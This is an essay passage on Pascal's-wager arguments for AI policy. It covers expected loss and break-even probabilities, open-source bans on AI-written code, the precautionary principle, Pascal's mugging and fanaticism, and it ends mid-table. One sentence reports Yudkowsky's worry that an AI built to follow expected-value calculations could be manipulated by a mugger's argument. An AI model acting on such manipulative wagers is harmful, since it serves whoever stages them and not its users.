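# Pascal's-wager arguments for policy commitments about AI: asymmetric costs, uncertainty and irreversibility

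## The wager argument and its premises

A wager argument supports a policy on the grounds that one way of being wrong would be worse than another, without offering evidence that one outcome is likely. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the French mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that a person who cannot tell whether God exists should live as if he does. People on opposing sides of debates about artificial intelligence (AI) use this reasoning to argue for pausing AI development, for refusing work that AI systems have written, and for adopting AI quickly. Each of these is a stance, meaning a policy that a person, organisation or government adopts towards AI. How well a stance turns out depends on AI quality, meaning how capable, reliable and safe future AI systems prove to be.

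People who argue this way usually concede that they cannot forecast AI quality, but they hold that the forecast matters less than one might think because one mistake would do little harm and the opposite mistake a great deal. That claim has several parts, which are easiest to distinguish in Pascal's original argument.

### Pascal's table

Pascal's wager starts from the premise that we can't determine by reason whether God exists. "Reason can decide nothing here," Pascal writes in *Pensées*, a collection of unfinished notes published in 1670, after his death. An imagined opponent suggests that the sensible course is not to bet at all. Pascal answers that the bet "is not optional", because a person who never takes up a religious life has in practice bet against God's existence. The choice then depends on which bet is better for the person making it.

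The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* reconstructs the argument in the standard terms of decision theory, the formal study of choice. A *state* is a way the world might be, and an *act* is something the chooser can do. Each act leads to an outcome in each state, and the *payoff* (philosophers usually say utility) is a number for how much the chooser values that outcome. Pascal's problem has two acts and two states.

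| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Wager for God** | Infinite happiness | A finite stake, lost |
| **Wager against God** | Misery | An ordinary life |

Pascal's first account of the wager is more optimistic than this table: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If that were true, the two payoffs in the right-hand column would be equal, wagering for God could never turn out worse than wagering against, and the bettor would hardly need to think about probabilities. But the opponent objects that he may "wager too much", since a religious life requires giving something up, and Pascal then treats the choice as a gamble in which the bettor has something to lose.

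Gambles call for two more terms. A *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the chooser takes a state to be. The *expected value* of an act is the sum, over all the states, of the act's payoff in that state times the state's probability. Pascal warms up with a game at even odds in which the player stakes one life. If the prize is three lives, the player comes out either two ahead or one behind, so the expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½, and playing beats staying out, which is worth 0. If the prize is only two lives the sum comes to 0 and the player may do either. Pascal then makes the prize an eternity of happiness. With *p* for the probability that God exists and *f* for the finite payoff of having wagered on him wrongly, the calculation becomes:

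expected value of wagering for God = *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f* = ∞

The result is the same for every *p* above zero, while wagering against God has, on the usual reading, only a finite expected value. (Infinite payoffs bring difficulties of their own, and so do rival gods.)

Pascal's calculation gives what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls prudential reasons for betting on God, meaning reasons drawn from the bettor's interests. It offers no evidence that God exists, which earlier arguments, such as Anselm's and Aquinas's, set out to prove. A strict atheist who sets the probability *p* at zero has no reason to take the bet, and everyone else can ignore the size of *p* only because the prize is infinite. When the payoffs are finite, as the harm from bad software surely is, the size of *p* matters again. Someone who makes a wager argument about AI therefore needs some view of how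 likely the bad outcome is, though not evidence that it is *likely*.

### Four premises

In its full form the AI version runs as follows.

Premise 1 (uncertainty): Nobody can tell at present how good future AI systems will be.

Premise 2 (asymmetry): Being wrong in one direction costs far more than being wrong in the other.

Premise 3 (cheapness): The recommended stance costs little.

Premise 4 (reversibility): Whoever adopts the stance can drop it later if it proves mistaken.

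Conclusion: Adopt the stance now.

Pascal used the first three premises. For uncertainty, he says that reason can decide nothing, and for asymmetry, he contrasts an infinite prize with a finite stake. He claims more than he needs to about how little the believer sacrifices. He says the believer will become honest, humble and generous, give up only "poisonous pleasures", and gain even in this life.

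Reversibility is a new consideration in the AI version of the wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wagering for God is a course of conduct that continues until death, and Pascal did not imagine an infinite reward for someone who wagers only briefly or intermittently, so his bettor has no trial period. The bettor also doesn't learn the result during his lifetime, so he could not use a right to change his mind the way a government or a company could after watching AI systems for a few years.

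Making the stance provisional makes the argument much easier to accept, since people who would reject a permanent ban may well agree to a temporary one. It also supports the premise that a mistaken stance would cause only a small loss. The total loss is roughly the loss per year times the number of years the stance stays in force, so a rule that does little harm over two years may do a lot over twenty. Arguing that the loss is small because the stance is temporary therefore assumes that somebody will end it, and that reasoning fails if nobody does.

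### A software project decides

Suppose the maintainers of an open-source software project, who review the changes outsiders offer to its public code and choose which to accept, must decide whether to refuse contributions written by AI. They do not know whether such code will turn out good or poor over the coming years.

| | AI-written code turns out good | AI-written code turns out poor |
|---|---|---|
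| **Refuse it** | The project forgoes useful work until it lifts the ban | The project avoids defects and wasted review |
| **Accept it** | The project gains useful work | Defects enter the code, and some stay hidden for years |

The wager argument for refusing AI contributions assumes that the maintainers cannot predict whether those contributions would help the project or introduce hidden defects, that hidden defects are worse than forgone help, that human contributors will keep the project going in the meantime, and that the maintainers can delete the rule whenever they like. As in Pascal's wager, they cannot abstain, because a project without an AI policy still accepts or rejects each change it receives.

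The table simplifies in two ways. It divides code quality into two columns, though quality comes in degrees and varies from task to task. And the expected-value formula, at least in this basic form, assumes that the act does not affect the state of the world. That is close to true for a single project, since its ban will barely affect how good AI-written code becomes. But a government that halts AI development changes which systems exist.

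The QEMU project, which develops an open-source program that lets one computer imitate another, reasoned in much this way when it adopted a ban on AI-generated code in June 2025. In *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators*, Berrangé gave mainly legal grounds, so the case for the ban did not rest purely on doubts about quality. QEMU's contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and he did not think anyone could credibly do so for AI output while its copyright status remained unsettled. But he also stated the reversibility premise. He expected the legal questions to be settled and the tools to mature, and concluded, "It's best to start strict and safe, then relax." Markus Armbruster, who submitted the patch, put it more generally in the cover letter, writing, "Relaxing policy is easier than tightening it." He offered this as common sense and gave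 no evidence for it.

Developers immediately disputed the premise that the policy would sacrifice little. In the discussion under Berrangé's patch, Michael Tsirkin asked for an exemption for mechanical rewriting, such as changing a function and having a language model update every place that calls it, and said that many clean-ups would follow. Kevin Wolf replied that conventional tools had solved that problem long ago. Stefan Hajnoczi answered that describing a change in plain language is easier than setting up those tools. They disagreed about how much the project gives up in the case shown in the upper left cell of the table.

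Other projects have similar rules. The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, forbids AI-assisted contributions in its *AI policy* (2024) because of copyright, ethical and quality concerns. It can revisit the ban if someone makes a case for a tool that raises none of these concerns. On 11 November 2026, the online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 projects with bans.

QEMU's promised reconsideration reached the mailing list in May 2026, when Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions*, proposed permitting AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. He argued that the tools had improved and that projects accepting AI-assisted work had so far met no serious legal trouble, which suggested that the probability of such trouble was not high. AI help with core code would require a maintainer's prior agreement, because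 other code comes to depend on core code and nobody can simply discard it when a problem surfaces long afterwards. Bonzini applied the reversibility test to each kind of contribution, whereas Armbruster had applied it to the policy as a whole.

### The argument in public debate

Wager reasoning about technology is older than the current AI debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1978 paper in which the philosopher Stephen Stich criticised the argument that recombinant DNA research should be totally banned because it might produce a bacterium against which humans had no defence. The AI versions differ widely, as two recent essays show.

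Toby Stuart (2025), in *The Philosophical Bet We All Need to Make*, written for Time, presents preparing for AI as a wager. Either AI transforms work, education and institutions within a few years or it does not. A society that prepares needlessly has paid for digital literacy, more flexible labour markets and some basic-income pilots, while a society that fails to prepare risks mass unemployment. Stuart adds that the preparations "aren't wasted" even if the labour market stays stable, much as Pascal ends by saying that the believer gains in this life too. But if preparing is the better choice in both cases, it is not a gamble, and the argument does not need the asymmetry in costs. The asymmetry matters only for measures that would be a loss in a stable world, which seem to include the basic-income pilots, since Stuart concedes they might prove unnecessary. He also cites forecasts, which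 readers can judge as ordinary evidence, including the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, that AI will eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

The writer Cory Doctorow uses the comparison with Pascal as a criticism in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), published on his site Pluralistic. The piece followed a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who wants international, publicly minded AI development. By Doctorow's account, Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of dangerous superhuman AI made it wildly irresponsible not to take measures against it. Doctorow, who does not think current techniques will lead to intelligence at all, compared this argument to Pascal's wager and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" He writes that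 the world has already spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI, and that whatever the next trillions fail to produce, enthusiasts can always say success is a little further off.

His examples are about money spent on building AI, so they count against people betting on its arrival more than against Bengio, who was arguing for precaution. But the question also applies to supporters of precaution. If several years pass without a catastrophe, they can say that the danger has not arrived yet or that the precautions worked. Being able to reverse their stance is therefore of little use unless they have said what would persuade them to do so.

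Doctorow closes by proposing what he calls a side-bet, which is to build open, auditable digital public goods now to counter the power of large corporations, and to use them against dangerous AI later if it comes. Like Stuart, he looks for an action that would help whether or not dangerous AI arrives. Bengio (2024) rejects the wager label. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he answers the objection that his argument is a Pascal's wager, and points to the evidence of rapid progress in AI. If that evidence is good, his case for precaution is not purely a wager argument.

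### Believing and acting

Pascal wanted his reader to believe in God, not just act religiously. His imagined opponent accepts the calculation but says he "cannot believe". Pascal tells him to imitate believers by taking holy water and having masses said, which will naturally make him believe and "deaden" his "acuteness". Many philosophers find this the least attractive part of the wager. One can accept that a belief would be beneficial and still think that beliefs should follow the evidence. The Victorian mathematician William Clifford went further and held that believing on insufficient evidence harms society by making people credulous.

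People can act on a possibility without believing it will happen. A driver has reason to wear a seat belt if she gives a crash some probability and finds the belt only a small nuisance, even if she does not believe she is about to crash. *When Is Pascal-Wager-esque Reasoning Sound?*, by the blogger hazemhasan, sets two conditions for such reasoning. Its conclusion must concern action, because people cannot believe on demand, and the asymmetry it relies on must be justified rather than assumed.

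Policy arguments can easily meet the condition about action, since a policy consists of things people do, such as enforcing a rule, spending money or stopping a project. Legislators who disagree entirely about AI can vote for the same pause. A maintainer who thinks AI-written code will probably turn out well can vote to refuse it this year, and Clifford would have no grounds to criticize her. Advocates sometimes go beyond recommending action. Stuart writes, "We must bet that transformation will happen," although his argument supports only preparing in case it does.

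The slip matters most when reversibility is one of the premises. The maintainers can lift their ban at the right time only if they stay open to evidence about the quality of AI-written code while the ban is in force. If two years of rejecting the code convince them that it is poor, they have followed Pascal's advice to unbelievers, which was to act as if they believed until they did, and they will see no reason to re-examine the code.

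## How asymmetric costs turn into a choice

Suppose the maintainers of the software project put numbers in their table. If they refuse AI-written code that would have been good, they lose 1 unit, because they miss out on useful work. If they accept code that turns out to be poor, they lose 9 units, because defects enter the program and somebody has to find them. In the other two cells they have made the right choice and lose nothing. The figures are made up, and a unit might be a month of one maintainer's time.

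| Loss in units | AI-written code turns out good | AI-written code turns out poor |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse it** | 1 | 0 |
| **Accept it** | 0 | 9 |

One act *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Someone who has a dominant act can choose it without using probabilities. Betting on God would be dominant in Pascal's wager if a bettor who lost really lost nothing. The maintainers have no dominant act, because refusing is better by 9 units if the code is poor and worse by 1 unit if it is good. They therefore need some way to weigh the two states against each other.

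### The break-even probability

The usual way is to compare expected losses. Write *p* for the probability that AI-written code turns out poor, *c* for the cost of refusing good code and *L* for the loss from accepting poor code. Then:

expected loss from refusing = (1 − *p*) × *c*

expected loss from accepting = *p* × *L*

Refusing has the lower expected loss when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*. Adding *p* × *c* to both sides turns this into *p* × (*c* + *L*) > *c*, and dividing by *c* + *L* gives:

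*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, above which the cautious act has the lower expected loss. With *c* = 1 and *L* = 9, it is 1/10. A maintainer who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the code is poor expects to lose 0.95 units by refusing it and 0.45 by accepting it, so she should accept. At 30 per cent, she expects to lose 0.7 by refusing and 2.7 by accepting, so she should refuse, even though she thinks the code will probably turn out well.

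This part of the wager argument is sound, and it corrects the common mistake of picking the policy that suits the most likely forecast. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Rendall (2017) adapts a medical example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor can treat a patient's moderate acne with either of two drugs. One will relieve the acne without curing it. The other has a 90 per cent chance of clearing it up and a 10 per cent chance of killing the patient. The second drug will probably give the best result, but the doctor plainly should not prescribe it.

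The formula also shows how unequal losses change the break-even probability. If both mistakes do equal harm, it is 50 per cent. At nine to one it is 10 per cent, and at ninety-nine to one it is 1 per cent. It stays above zero as long as the losses are finite and refusing does some harm. Someone who argues that poor code would do nine times as much harm as a needless ban therefore also needs a reason to think that the chance of poor code is above 10 per cent.

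The case for fire insurance, the stock example of sensible precaution, also depends on probability. In Rendall's version, the policy costs $200 a year and is worth $500,000 to the owner if the house burns down, so the break-even probability is 200/500,000, or 0.04 per cent. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 1,000. If the owner thinks the first adviser is 60 per cent likely to be right, the combined chance is 0.046 per cent and she should insure. At 70 per cent, the combined chance falls to 0.037 per cent and she should not. Although the possible loss is about 2,500 times the premium, the decision still depends on how much she trusts each adviser.

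Maintainers rarely have figures like these, but they may not need an exact value for *p*. If they agree that it lies between 15 and 40 per cent, the whole range is above the threshold, so refusing has the lower expected loss. If the range is 3 to 30 per cent, the threshold falls inside it and the formula doesn't settle the choice. They can then look for more evidence or decide how pessimistic to be. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for pessimism. Ambiguity aversion is the view that people who cannot settle on a single probability should decide as if the least favourable one in their range were correct, which here is 30 per cent. Risk avoidance is the view that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known.

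The costs are as open to dispute as the probability. When Michael Tsirkin said that a ban would rule out many clean-ups to QEMU's code, he was in effect saying that *c* was larger than the ban's supporters thought. If *c* is 3 instead of 1, the break-even probability rises from 10 to 25 per cent. Each year of the ban also adds to *c*, and an irreversible refusal raises the break-even probability further.

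The two losses also fall on different people. Maintainers give up the help, while users of the program suffer many of the defects, and some philosophers would give extra weight to harm to people who did not choose the risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Simon Caney's argument that the affluent people who gamble with the climate get almost all the benefits, while the dangers fall above all on poor countries. Others hold that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to benefit them. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, replies that regulation is itself a government action, so the same strict duty applies to any harm it causes. A ratio of nine to one may therefore include a moral judgement as well as an estimate of damage, and people who accept the estimate can still reject the judgement.

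### Choosing without a probability

Many people who make wager arguments would say they cannot give even a range for *p*, because nobody can tell how good future AI will be. In decision theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the terms, *risk* means that the chooser knows the possible outcomes and can give them probabilities, *uncertainty* means that she knows the outcomes but has at best partial or imprecise probabilities, and *ignorance* means that she does not know all the outcomes. Two well-known rules apply under uncertainty.

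Under *maximin*, the chooser takes the act whose worst outcome is the least bad. Refusing AI-written code could lose at most 1 unit and accepting it could lose 9, so maximin favours refusal. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, but it ignores everything except each act's worst case. In the encyclopedia's example, one act yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first even if the chance of ending up with 5 is only 1 in 100, so the chooser gives up a probable gain of 8 to avoid an improbable loss of 1.

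*Minimax regret* accounts for missed gains. An act's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and that of the best available act. The chooser takes the act whose largest possible regret is smallest. The maintainers' loss table already measures each act against the better one in its column, so its entries are regrets. The largest regret is 1 for refusing and 9 for accepting, so the rule favours refusing whatever the probability.

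With two acts and two states, minimax regret picks the less harmful mistake. Comparing expected losses at even odds gives the same choice, so what looks like an argument from asymmetry alone also, in effect, treats the two states as equally likely. Even odds may be a tolerable guess for a maintainer who has no idea how AI-written code will turn out. But if she has good grounds for putting the chance of poor code at 5 per cent, using minimax regret means ignoring them.

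The two rules agree about the software project but can disagree elsewhere. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying and someone proposes adding iron acetate to it. Some scientists think this will save the lake, others think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die whatever anyone does. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the side effects on land animals that drink from it at −5. Doing nothing yields −12 at worst, while adding the chemical yields −17 if the lake still dies, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the largest regret is 7 for doing nothing and 5 for adding the chemical, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the cautious choice here. Chisholm and Clarke defend minimax regret as the better rule for precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. People who agree to be cautious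 can therefore still disagree about which rule to follow.

A more awkward feature of minimax regret appears when the maintainers add a third act. Suppose someone proposes handing the whole project to AI agents, which would write, review and merge the code themselves. This act would gain 10 units if AI turns out good and lose 20 if it turns out poor. The payoffs of the other two acts stay the same.

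| Payoff (regret in brackets) | AI turns out good | AI turns out poor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuse AI-written code** | −1 (11) | 0 (0) | 11 |
| **Accept AI-written code** | 0 (10) | −9 (9) | 10 |
| **Hand the project to AI agents** | 10 (0) | −20 (20) | 20 |

If AI turns out good, the handover is now the best act, and it beats each of the other two by more than they differ from each other. The largest regret rises from 1 to 11 for refusing and from 9 to 10 for accepting. Minimax regret now favours accepting AI-written code, even though neither refusing nor accepting has changed.

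Critics object that a preference between two acts should depend only on what those two acts would bring about. Decision theorists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The rule ranks the handover last, yet proposing it reverses the ranking of the other two. A maintainer who wanted to lift the ban could succeed by proposing a plan she expected everyone to reject. The problem is worse in AI policy because nobody has a complete list of the options, and each new, bolder scheme could change the ranking of the modest ones.

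A defender of the rule might answer that the third act shows that good AI could be worth 10 units to the project, so refusing it gives up more than anyone had noticed. That is a fair reason to compare refusing with handing over, but not to change the comparison between refusing and accepting, which still differ by 1 unit if AI is good and by 9 if it is poor. Under expected loss, the break-even probability between those two acts is 10 per cent with or without the third.

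Under expected value, the handover is best on these payoffs when *p* is below 11/31, or about 35 per cent, and refusing is best above that. Accepting AI-written code, the choice under minimax regret, is not the best of the three at any value of *p*.

### The precautionary principle

In public policy, the wager argument usually appears as the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has established the harm. Its supporters point to cases such as asbestos, where by the time scientists had proved the link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, contains a mild version, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.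 The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, calls for precautionary measures outright and puts the burden of proof on those who propose the risky activity. Gentoo's ban is similar because it stays in force until someone makes the case for a particular tool.

The German philosopher Hans Jonas gave an early version in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1984). He thought that uncertainty about the long-term effects of technology was itself a reason to adopt a rule of giving "the prophecy of doom" greater heed than "the prophecy of bliss". Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, complain that he does not say how much greater. The amount matters a lot, because a little extra heed might mean treating *L* as somewhat larger than it is, which would lower the break-even probability a little,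 whereas absolute priority for the bad forecast comes close to maximin.

Jonas limited his rule to well-grounded possibilities of disaster, which he distinguished from "mere fearful fantasies". Rendall reads him as recommending a bet, a claim about how people should act, not what they should believe, and defends the rule as a shortcut. He argues that people will do better by ruling out any gamble that could ruin humanity's future than by calculating the expected value each time. He would keep the rule for a small number of truly apocalyptic risks, because applied more widely it would forbid too much. Bad patches in an open-source program fall well outside that limit. People have to decide whether advanced AI falls inside it before they can apply Jonas's rule to AI.

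According to Turner and Hartzell, the philosopher Neil Manson, in a 2002 paper, found the same three components in every version of the precautionary principle: a kind of harm, a standard for how much people must know about the link between an activity and the harm, and a remedy. Different choices for each component produce very different rules.

Manson used the scheme to criticise what he called the catastrophe principle, in which the harm is a catastrophe and the standard of knowledge is mere possibility. He objected that nobody can rule out that the remedy will also lead to a catastrophe. For example, cuts in greenhouse-gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, the rise of militarist regimes and then a nuclear war. This parallels the many-gods objection to Pascal, that some other god might punish the believer. The objection works equally well against a halt to AI development,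 since one can imagine a disaster that only the abandoned systems would have prevented.

The obvious repair is to require more than a mere possibility of harm. Rendall points out that if the stakes are very large but finite, probabilities still count, and he thinks that higher emissions are much more likely than emissions cuts to impoverish the world permanently. That seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that one can choose without probabilities. Turner and Hartzell also object that the more evidence a rule requires before it applies, the less it helps in cases of real scientific uncertainty, which are the cases people wanted it for.

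The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) tries to keep maximin by confining it to situations where it makes sense. He takes his conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and with one that Gardiner added in 2006 there are four:

- The choosers lack reliable information about probabilities.
- They care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious act secures.
- The other acts could have unacceptable outcomes.
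- Those outcomes are realistic, and not just conceivable.

Gardiner argues that climate change plausibly meets these conditions. Some predicted effects are catastrophic, the probability of abrupt changes is unknown, and the usual estimate at the time was that stabilising emissions would cost 2 per cent of world output.

The software project fits Gardiner's conditions much less well. The maintainers may lack reliable probabilities, and hidden defects are certainly realistic. But projects routinely tolerate defects in human-written code, so a loss of 9 units, though bad, is not unacceptable. The second condition also looks doubtful, since some QEMU developers cared enough about the gains to ask for exemptions. Gardiner's principle therefore gives the ban little support, and the maintainers still have to compare expected losses, which requires some estimate of *p*.

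Arguments about catastrophic AI fit the conditions better. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, argues that a precautionary maximin strategy may be justified where a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can yet quantify, and calls AI "a prime example" of such a technology. Gardiner's third condition is then easy to meet, but the second is much harder, because many people expect great benefits from AI and care a good deal about them.

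### Can precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". By the strong form he means a rule that requires regulation of an activity even when nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. But regulation creates risks too, as does doing nothing. If the maintainers refuse AI-written code, they may leave open a security hole that an AI-written patch would have closed. The rule therefore forbids them both to accept the code and to refuse it, although they must do one or the other.

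Sunstein then asks why so many people find clear guidance in a rule that forbids everything. He answers that they look at only some of the risks. Most often, he thinks, they overlook the side effects of regulation. They also fix on dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how probable those dangers are, and assume that nature is benign. Loss aversion often plays a large part too. People dislike a loss much more than they like an equal gain, so they give more weight to a new technology's possible harms than to its possible benefits.

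If he is right, the maintainers should be suspicious of their own numbers. In their table *L* is damage to something they already have and *c* is help they have never had, so loss aversion would make them overestimate *L* and underestimate *c*. They could check this by imagining that the project had accepted AI-written code for years and somebody now proposed to stop, which would make the help something to lose. If they would give different figures in that case, part of the nine-to-one ratio comes from their current policy.

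As an objection to precaution in general, though, the argument is narrower than it seems. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Alan Randall replies that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Gardiner's conditions are stricter still. They could produce a deadlock only if both acts could have unacceptable outcomes, but then the cautious act would not guarantee an acceptable minimum, so the conditions would not be met.

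Sunstein replies that if the principle applies only when people care little about what they give up, it applies only to trivial cases and cannot cover climate change, because cutting emissions is very expensive. Gardiner (2010), in *Ethics and climate change*, responds that a cost can be large in dollars and still matter little compared with what it buys. If people could rule out a climate catastrophe and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for some luxury goods, they might reasonably care little about the delay, whatever its price. Gardiner had earlier quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's calculation that if the United States permanently lost 2 per cent of its output, its income per head would double by 2062 instead of 2060.

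This is a good reply for a cost like Schelling's. For AI, its strength depends on what people expect to give up, and they disagree about that far more than economists did about the 2 per cent. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though he allows that it can be attractive when regulators cannot assign probabilities at all. Even then, he urges caution if a technology offers "miracles", his term for a small or unknown chance of an extraordinarily large benefit. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases thinks a pause would sacrifice much more than two years of luxuries. Gardiner could accept this, since he thinks that critics of precaution often dispute whether its conditions hold, not whether the principle is reasonable. The dispute about pausing AI seems to be largely of that kind.

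Steel is not satisfied with Gardiner's defence. He notes that when a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and costs almost nothing, many rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it. Such easy cases therefore don't show which rule to follow when precaution is expensive, as it usually is in real disputes.

His own reply to Sunstein is that a precaution must be in proportion to the threat, a requirement he divides into two tests. *Consistency* means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means that among the precautions that pass, people should prefer those that sacrifice less. A rule that bans anything that might cause irreversible harm usually fails the first test, because the ban itself might cause some, but a rule that requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm can pass. The maintainers could justify refusal consistently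 if they had seen AI-written patches introduce hidden defects and had no comparable evidence of harm from turning patches away. The efficiency test might then lead them from a full ban towards something like Bonzini's proposal for QEMU, since limiting AI to tests, documentation and small fixes would sacrifice less, if it protects the core code just as well.

Steel's tests answer the charge of paralysis, but as Munthe (2019) objects in *The Black Hole Challenge*, they do not determine how much precaution to take. Efficiency keeps down the cost of a chosen level of precaution but does not set that level. People also need a view about the acceptable *price of precaution*, in which Munthe includes direct costs, indirect costs and missed opportunities. One of his suggestions is that the acceptable price rises sharply when people already have an option that is good enough and the alternatives carry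 more drastic risks. A project that can manage on human contributions has such an option, so on this view it can reasonably spend a lot of time checking AI-written code before it accepts any. A project that is running out of human contributors cannot wait as long, even if it has the same doubts about the code.

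## Very small probabilities and wagers that point the other way

The worse the bad outcome, the lower the break-even probability. If poor code cost the maintainers 999,999 units instead of 9, any chance of it above one in a million would justify their ban. The formula sets no lower limit on the break-even probability, so anyone can use it to justify a precaution against a very unlikely disaster, or a gamble on a very unlikely benefit, by describing the stakes as large enough. Critics who call an argument about AI a Pascal's wager often have this fault in mind.

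### Infinite payoffs

Pascal went to the limit. With an infinite prize the break-even probability is zero, so any chance at all will do. But multiplying an infinite payoff by a smaller probability leaves it infinite, and this spoils the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the objection to papers by the philosophers Duff in 1986 and Alan Hájek in 2003. Suppose the bettor tosses a coin, wagers for God if it lands heads and wagers against God if it lands tails. Then:

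expected value of tossing the coin = ½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite amount) = ∞

A bettor who will wager for God only if his lottery ticket wins does as well in expectation as someone who wagers for God outright. A person who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger has some small chance of ending up a believer anyway, and so does a person who works hard at avoiding belief. All these acts have infinite expected value, so the bettor has no reason to prefer Pascal's advice to going out for a hamburger.

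Bradley Monton replied in 2011 that a bettor whose coin lands tails has the same reason to toss it again, so he is certain to get heads eventually. Robertson pointed out that this isn't true of every gamble. A bettor could roll a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on, wagering for God only if he rolls a 1, and his chance of ever doing so would be one half. A better repair, which Hájek himself has offered in several forms, is to represent the value of salvation so that a smaller chance of it is worth less. Wagering outright then beats tossing the coin, but only because the argument again depends on how large the probabilities are.

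People who reject Pascal's assumptions still face a problem with infinite payoffs. If they give even a tiny probability to his being right about the payoffs, every act has infinite expected value, so all acts are equally good. If they also give some probability to an infinitely bad outcome, the expected value becomes infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

An advocate of caution about AI would run into the same trouble if she gave humanity's survival infinite value to make her case overwhelming. Any policy that left some chance of survival, including building AI as fast as possible, would then have infinite expected value, so she would have no ground for preferring her own policy.

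### Pascal's mugging

Very large finite stakes cause a different problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers high. The story is absurd, but perhaps not improbable enough to offset the number of victims. One standard approach halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra binary digit in its shortest full description. Because a short description can name a huge number, the stranger can add arrows and increase the number of victims far faster than he reduces the probability of his story. A strict calculation of expected value therefore favours paying him.

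Yudkowsky would not pay the stranger, though he could not say exactly what was wrong with the calculation. A person would instinctively laugh the stranger off, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such calculations would lack that instinct, and that a philosopher could take control of it as a joke.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue with easier numbers. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal values the 10 livres in his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word. His expected gain in happy days is:

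(1 / 10,000,000,000,000,000) × 1,000,000,000,000,000,000 − 1 = 99

This deal breaks even at a probability of one in a quintillion, and Pascal's estimate is a hundred times higher. He admits he sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Earlier in the conversation, when the mugger was offering money, Pascal lowered the probability as the promises grew. He allowed a 1-in-1,000 chance that the man would come back with 100 livres, but a much lower one that he would come back with 20,000. As long as the probability falls at least as fast as the prize rises, a bigger promise never makes the deal better. So the mugger's trick is to ask how likely it is that he can deliver on *any* promise, however extravagant. Once Pascal has named a figure, it stays fixed and the mugger can make the prize as large as he likes. The same thing can happen in an argument about AI if someone first gets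 agreement to a small chance of "disaster" and only then says how big the disaster is.

The mugger can make the argument without appealing to magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday act will affect it.

### The dispute over fanaticism

One reply to Pascal's-wager arguments is that a sensible person does not give up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast. This reply rejects what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that however good the sure thing and however small the chance, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Most people find fanaticism hard to believe, but rejecting it also has implications that are hard to accept.

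In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of exchanges, each for a ticket that is good for ten times as many years but has a 0.1 per cent lower chance of working.

| Exchanges made | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
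| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

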